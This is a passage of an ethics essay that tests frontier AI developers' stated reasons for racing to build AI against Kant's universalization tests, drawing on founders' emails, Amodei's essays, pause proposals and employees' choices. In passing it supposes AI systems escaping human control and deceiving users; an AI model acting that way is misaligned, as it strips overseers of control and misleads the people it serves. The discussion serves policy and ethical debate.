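Each verdict calls for a different response. If the work is wrong, all four engineers should stop once they know it, and outsiders have a reason to ask the firm to end the project. If only Petra acts wrongly, she has to change her policy but may be able to keep her job. If Ruth has only given her brother a bad justification, she owes him a better explanation.

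The duty to the farmers could make the work wrong even if Ruth's replacement would be careless. Ruth could say that the farmers are safer with her in the post than with the other applicant. That would be a good reason for them to want her there, but it does not mean they have agreed to live near the missile.

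## Frontier AI developers' stated reasons under both tests

Some frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, make a claim similar to Ruth's that the farmers are safer with her in the post. They warn that the technology could do enormous harm, and they give reasons why they should build it anyway. One of the earliest explanations sounds more like Walter's.

In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". "If it's going to happen anyway," he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with the technology belonging to the world through some sort of nonprofit. Musk thought this was probably worth a conversation, and by the end of the year they had helped found OpenAI. The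 exchange came out in Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

### A race against Google

Altman's reasoning is close to the racing maxim, but he never says that Google is less careful. Without that premise, his purpose is only for someone other than Google to win.

In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever wrote on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman to their fellow OpenAI founders, Musk and Altman, that OpenAI's goal was to avoid a dictatorship built on AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things a human can). They shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's DeepMind, could create one. But they also told Musk that the structure he wanted could give him "unilateral absolute control", and told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement.

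Musk distrusted Hassabis, and Sutskever distrusted Musk. If everyone with such a suspicion and enough money starts a laboratory, there will be many laboratories, and at most one can be first. Such a world is conceivable, so the maxim passes the contradiction in conception test on the usual logical reading. On the practical reading, it passes only if rushing to be first does not make the winner's technology less safe. The contradiction in will test depends on much the same fact, because a rational agent could hardly will a crowded race if the crowding made a catastrophe likely.

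The founders may also have acted on another maxim. Altman proposed "startup-like compensation" for the staff if the project worked. Sutskever and Brockman admitted in 2017 that they had not objected sooner to Musk's demand for control because they had let the idea of a financial return drive their decisions. If they would have kept building for the money even after they stopped worrying about Google, they were acting at least partly on the indifferent maxim, which fails the contradiction in will test when the danger is great enough.

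### Hinton's "normal excuse"

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about AI's dangers. According to Fortune (2023), he told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

Hinton mentions no purpose, so neither test applies to his remark. If he had known of the danger and done the research out of curiosity or for his reputation, his maxim would resemble Petra's and fail for the same reason. But a person can only be judged on the maxim he had when he acted. If Hinton did not think the work was dangerous at the time, none of the three maxims describes him, and his remark is, as he says, a consolation for something he now regrets.

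When Zhao (2025) later asked Hinton about his responsibility in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he answered that without him things might have taken "a week or two" longer, so he did not feel that guilty. This is more careful than the excuse, because he concedes that he made some difference. A delay of a week or two hardly mattered when AI could do very little, but it could matter more to a company that is about to train a system capable of doing AI research.

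### Anthropic's reasons for building

People often attribute to Anthropic the view that powerful AI is coming regardless. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the point less fatalistically in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He calls it reckless to build the technology too fast, but thinks that refusing to build it would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian states.

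Amodei explains Anthropic's strategy more fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He says that if the company builds carefully, publishes its safety methods and argues for regulation, the overall risk from AI could be lower than it would be without Anthropic. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

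This is the mitigating maxim on the scale of a company. Unlike Ruth, who occupies a post that a careless applicant would otherwise have, Anthropic did not take anyone's place, since Google and OpenAI carried on after it opened. Like the director of the tenth laboratory, it therefore has to reduce its rivals' risks by enough to make up for the risk it adds.

Amodei describes one way Anthropic tries to spread responsible practices to other companies. When a candidate accepts a job because of such a practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says more critically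 that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so induces other companies to join both races.

Suppose every company tried to lead in order to improve the others. Only one could lead, but Amodei thinks the strategy also works to some extent for companies that are behind, so universal adoption need not defeat its purpose. Whether a rational agent could will that world depends on whether good practices would spread before competition left too little time to adopt them. Amodei's September essay is evidence that they would not. He wrote that he had recently become convinced that investing in risk prevention was not enough, and that companies must also slow down so that prevention can keep up. If he is right, a Race to the Top at the present speed would leave everyone in too much danger.

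### China and the American rivals

Amodei also argues that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which fits the racing maxim. Anthropic likewise holds that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". Whether a state is authoritarian is a matter of fact, so this version avoids the circle of suspicion among OpenAI's founders. But a Chinese researcher might be just as worried about a few American companies controlling the technology, and could adopt a racing maxim too.

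Someone defending a single company's work may argue both that its American rivals would carry on if it stopped and that China would then develop the technology first. The first claim weakens the second, because if the rivals carried on at the same speed, the United States would probably keep its lead without the company. The fear of China is a reason against all the American companies stopping, which is how Amodei uses it, but it does not show that any particular company has to build the technology.

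He could reply that the country needs a careful company in the lead, not just an American one. That is a good reply, but the company then has to show, again, that it is more careful than OpenAI and Google.

### Racing to gain time

Some people defend racing as a way to gain time for safety. The blogger Scott Alexander calls one such strategy Plan C. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the good companies accelerate as fast as they can, build very powerful AI with as long a lead as possible, use the lead to make it safer, and release it just before careless rivals overtake them. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks this is basically the same as a much more domineering American plan to win the race, because in both cases people reason that they are the good guys and should therefore accelerate.

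Plan C comes closer to a practical contradiction than the other reasons do, because its purpose is to gain a lead over other companies. If every company that considers itself careful speeds up by the same amount, none of them gains time on the others, and all of them reach the dangerous stage sooner. Universal adoption would then defeat the maxim's purpose, as universal cheating would in an entrance examination. The maxim avoids the contradiction if careless companies cannot speed up too, since the careful companies would then gain time on them.

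The available lead seems short. The pseudonymous critic CA23 argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) that Anthropic is following a plan of this kind, and expects it to end up with less than a month of lead to spend. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If he is right, no company can gain enough time by racing, and careful companies would have to get it by agreement.

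### Relaxing when a rival relaxes

A company's published policy can also be treated as a maxim, since it states what the company will do and in what circumstances. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A company that makes such a commitment promises to pause whether or not its rivals do. Dropping it allows the company to adopt a policy that depends on its rivals, but does not oblige it to follow them.

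A company's simplest policy of this kind would be "To avoid losing ground, I will relax my safeguards when a rival relaxes its own." Suppose there are five companies, with safeguards rated from 0 (none) to 10 (the strictest anyone knows how to build). The table compares two other policies with a version of this one in which a company matches its laxest rival.

| Policy | Possible levels if all five follow it | Result if one company stays at 2 regardless |
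|---|---|---|
| Keep safeguards at 8 whatever rivals do | 8 | The other four stay at 8 |
| Match the laxest rival | Any level from 0 to 10, the same for all five | The other four end up at 2 or lower |
| Stay one step above the laxest rival, up to 10 | 10 | The other four end up at 3 |

The matching policy allows a world where everyone's safeguards are at 10 and one where everyone's are at 0. A rational agent could will the first but not the second, and, like the ten engineers' rule, the policy does not determine which one results. It also makes safeguards much easier to lose than to restore. If one company weakens its safeguards, the other four follow. If all five are at 0, four must break the policy by tightening their safeguards before it requires the fifth to do the same.

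The third policy sounds more responsible, and if every company follows it, all of them must reach 10, because whichever company has the weakest safeguards has to raise them a step above its laxest rival's. But if one company stays at 2, the others can stop at 3 and still truthfully say that they are more careful than the worst. The ideal world objection applies again here, since the policy easily passes Kant's tests but gives almost no protection against one careless company.

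A better defence of relaxing safeguards appeals to what they are for. Amodei distinguishes the danger that people misuse AI, for example to build a biological weapon, from the danger that its developers lose control of it. If a rival has already released a system that will help anyone build the weapon, another company's refusals may protect few people. Loss of control is different, because each company's system can escape control separately, and a rival's carelessness does not make one's own system any safer. A company that relaxes both kinds of safeguard because a rival did can therefore, at best, excuse relaxing the ones against misuse.

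Companies also have to decide who may make exceptions. William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, recalls in *Principles for the AGI Race* that the first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy for measuring and responding to severe risks, did not say whether the company would release systems at the "Critical" level, which could endanger humanity as a whole. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether one couldn't imagine wanting to deploy such a system. Saunders and several others argued that OpenAI should commit to not releasing systems at the High or Critical level unless it could reduce the risk, and the company made that commitment.

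Such a situation is easy to imagine, so the executive's question is hard to answer case by case. But if OpenAI may release a Critical system whenever it thinks doing so is right, so may every company that trusts its own judgement. A rational agent who would not trust all these companies has reason to reject the exception.

### Asking for a common rule while building

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of a real risk that AI's capabilities would outgrow anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among those who signed.

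Wieland's proposal left open whether rival laboratories would themselves prefer to slow down. The letter shows that at least some of their most senior people want to be able to. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. This evidence makes the rivals look more like the fishers than like job applicants. But the employees who signed the letter asked for the option of slowing down without promising to use it, and they signed for themselves rather than for their companies.

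The letter is also some evidence of what developers can will. Someone who builds at full speed because others do, while wishing that everyone would go slower, cannot will that his present conduct become universal law. He is like the engineer who wishes nobody would build the missile. But the letter shows only what its signatories wish, so the case against a colleague who never worried about the danger must still rest on the threat to the means he needs for his ends.

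Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He wants a law that makes everyone build more slowly. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes his proposal, under which companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and the government could block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk.

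There is a good case that Amodei can consistently ask for this law while Anthropic keeps building without it. A rich man can campaign for higher taxes and pay only what he owes until they pass. He isn't making an exception of himself, because the law he wants would cover him too. Amodei also says openly what Anthropic is doing, so he isn't a hypocrite in Piper's sense. What he asks for is close to what Kant requires of people who live without a common government.

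Anthropic has also taken some steps alone. It committed to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and will try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones.

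Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" for a company in such a close race, but Lifland's model suggests that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, partly because Anthropic's research continued in the meantime. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. He expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps to it while AI is speeding up AI research. It would then delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. So these steps are better evidence that Anthropic is sincere than that the danger has fallen much.

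The comparison with taxes is also too generous to the company. While it waits for a law, the company exposes people to a danger they never agreed to, which is worse than leaving the treasury short of some money, as the rich man does while he waits for his tax law. The company can't excuse this to those people by pointing out that its rivals haven't held back.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that led the effort, published *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) the day before the company sold shares to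 the public. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that more than a thousand people had signed the statement within a week, and that the sale raised over $81 billion.

Warning about a technology while building it is not in itself a contradiction. Rotblat feared the atomic bomb and worked on it. The charge about weakened pledges is more serious, because a company shows whether it wants a common rule partly by what it will accept to its own disadvantage. The money matters for the same reason, since a company that has just taken $81 billion from investors will find it harder to choose a rule that would make it lose its lead. But the signatories include both Nate Soares, who runs an institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of accelerating AI. They can agree that Anthropic's conduct does not match its reputation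 without agreeing on what it ought to do.

How developers have responded to proposed rules gives more evidence than either side's rhetoric, and their record is mixed. In June 2015, shortly after assuring Musk that their laboratory would aggressively support all regulation, Altman proposed holding back a public letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way. He wrote in the message, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, that he expected more people to support it then. Waiting may have been good tactics, but it meant adding a competitor before asking for rules.

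When California was considering the safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, Anthropic successfully argued for removing a new state body that would have advised on frontier models. Saunders thought this undermined public authority over decisions that endanger the public, though he gave Anthropic some credit for later calling the amended bill feasible. By November 2026, Amodei was asking for the government to have the power to block his own company's models, which is a much larger concession if he is sincere.

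Lifland would negotiate before building, the reverse of Amodei's order. He thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless. Even then, it should go as slowly as it can without losing. Both men want an agreement, and neither plan clearly does better under Kant's tests. But Lifland's plan puts Americans at risk of falling behind during the talks, while Amodei's exposes everyone to the risks of the technology.

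### Would one company's stopping change what others do?

The excuse requires that a company's refusal would make little or no difference to what others build. Several people who work in the industry think so. Leo Gao of OpenAI, in a personal comment on the employees' letter, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that if the leading companies paused now, the trailing ones would catch up, and companies would simply take greater risks. A company can afford precautions, in his view, only if it has a lead. (An AI company sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not affect his views.)

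In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its first model before ChatGPT came out because it did not want to start a race. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so one company's restraint may not be enough to prevent one. But holding back a product that few people know about is very different from publicly stopping because the technology is too dangerous, so this case is weak evidence of how rivals, governments or their staff would respond to a public stop.

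Amodei's account of the Race to the Top gives some reason to expect rivals to respond if a leading company stopped its research. If a few job candidates can change a rival's practices by explaining why they turned it down, it would be surprising if such a shutdown changed nothing. He could answer that rivals copy Anthropic to compete with it for staff and customers, and that it would attract fewer of both if it stopped. This answer would let him avoid contradicting himself, but he still can't count companies' influence on each other only when it favours building.

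Alexander's case against stopping rests on the excuse and also on an argument from replacement, that careless companies would build the technology if careful ones left. He criticizes a position he calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition, on which SURA's supporters think that companies worried about alignment must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. As Mowshowitz summarizes him, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that without one, stopping alone damages the chances of a good outcome.

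Mowshowitz agrees that we should be uncertain whether a pause will happen, and considers this Alexander's best point. But he thinks moderate versions of SURA would probably help even if the race continues, because they raise awareness and stop careful companies from using up the remaining time. He also puts the burden of proof on the builder, who needs a very good reason to keep making something that might kill everyone.

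Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who also signed the statement against Anthropic, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of the proposal. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he suggests that one frontier company unilaterally stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if others do not follow. The company would lose some of its lead, but it would not permanently leave the field to careless rivals.

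This proposal does much better under universalization than waiting for others to stop, a policy that lets every company keep building forever. If every company stops first and resumes only if the others don't follow, they all stop and none has a reason to resume. The maxim also limits the damage when other companies don't share it, unlike the policy of staying one step more careful than the laxest rival.

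Irving's objection to such promises is that the company has to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its pause is working, and companies don't tend to act on such evidence. A rival that dislikes the idea might also keep building for a few months and wait for the pause to expire. A half-hearted company could stop for a week, announce that nobody had followed, and resume with a clear conscience. It would help if the company said in advance how long the pause will last and what would count as following.

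Conditional offers to stop have some precedent. Saunders mentions OpenAI's "merge and assist" clause, a promise to stop competing with a careful project that came close to AGI first and to help it instead. He gives OpenAI some credit for this but thinks it was mostly unrealistic. The racing maxim nevertheless implies such a promise, because someone who builds only to beat careless rivals has no reason to beat a careful one. In his September essay, Amodei proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander as saying that if governments won't agree on a mutual pause, his second choice is for the companies most concerned about alignment to arrange one among themselves.

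People who disagree about whether a company should stop alone often agree about companies stopping together. Their dispute is partly about whether rivals would agree to stop, and a company that has never made its rivals a definite offer has little evidence that they would refuse.

### Why an employee's choice is different

An engineer at Anthropic or OpenAI can decide whether to work there, in which job, and for how long, but she cannot pause the company. If the company's reason for racing fails the tests, she isn't necessarily acting wrongly, because she may have a better reason than her employer. Nor does a good reason on the company's part justify her work if she is acting on a different one. If she says that she is there to keep AI in careful hands but would move to the most reckless rival for twice the salary, she is acting on the indifferent maxim.

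By Alexander's definition, supporters of SURA want worried employees to quit whether they work on capabilities or alignment. That seems too broad. A researcher who makes systems more capable adds directly to the feared danger, while one who tests whether they deceive their users is more like the engineer who builds locks for the missile. But the tester faces the same problem as that engineer. If the company would not dare to train a larger system without her tests, her work helps it go faster.

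By the definition Saunders gives employees, Alice is racing if she thinks an action that would be bad for other people is justified because it makes her more likely to beat Bob, and because her winning would be better for the world. She is racing even if nothing she does makes Bob hurry. Saunders adds that a Western AGI laboratory is in a race if an employee there thinks it would be better for everyone to go more slowly. Many signatories of the employees' letter probably think this.

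Saunders does not forbid racing, but he wants those who race to follow certain principles. They should write down what would make them stop and plan how they would do it. They should find out how close their rivals really are, to avoid what he calls racing "your own shadow", and weigh how bad a rival's victory would be against the dangers of the race. They should also seriously try alternatives such as negotiation, even if these seem unlikely to succeed. Saunders takes Rotblat as one of his models, and an employee could use the principles to check whether her purpose is still the one that brought Rotblat to the bomb project.

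His reasoning resembles Kant's in that he asks which rules would be good for people in similar situations to adopt. But he chooses rules by their consequences, and prefers ones that limit the damage when a person is wrong about the world or herself. His rules are therefore a useful supplement to the mitigating and racing maxims, which pass both tests most easily when people judge carefulness correctly.

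He is also much stricter about risk than most companies could comfortably be. Before anyone imposes a significant risk on others, he wants independent people to have reviewed the case for it, with benefits perhaps ten times the costs. He suggests that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of the first atomic bomb test igniting the atmosphere was probably too high. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) describes an exchange about a much larger estimated risk from AI. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, saying that the people building these systems sincerely believe they could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate above 10% within ten years.

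That is more than a hundred times Saunders's figure, though it covers a decade of work by the whole industry rather than a single test. Two people who largely agree about the danger can still make different choices. An alignment researcher might stay because he expects to lower that 10%, which could be a good reason if he is right. But he has to be able to say what he has lowered, or what he would do if he found he had lowered nothing.

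Saunders's last principle is to notice when one can no longer uphold the others. The warning signs include being kept in the dark, seeing bad decisions go uncorrected, and having no way to hold leaders accountable. He thinks the safest default is to leave at that point. At OpenAI he proposed changes, felt leadership ignored him, and eventually resigned.

His account also gives some support for staying. He reports that many, and perhaps all, of the people who spoke up against releasing Critical systems later left the company. If so, OpenAI lost the employees most likely to object the next time. But even after they had been there for years, the chief executive could still overrule the company's safety advisers, so it is hard to know how much they would have prevented by staying.

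Saunders had planned to leave quietly, for the sake of colleagues who still thought it worth staying. He changed his mind because of an agreement that threatened departing employees with the loss of equity worth millions of dollars if they criticized OpenAI. The company has since taken steps to undo these agreements, under pressure from inside and outside. An employee who justifies her job on the grounds that she is ready to object should find out in advance whether she would be free to say why she left.
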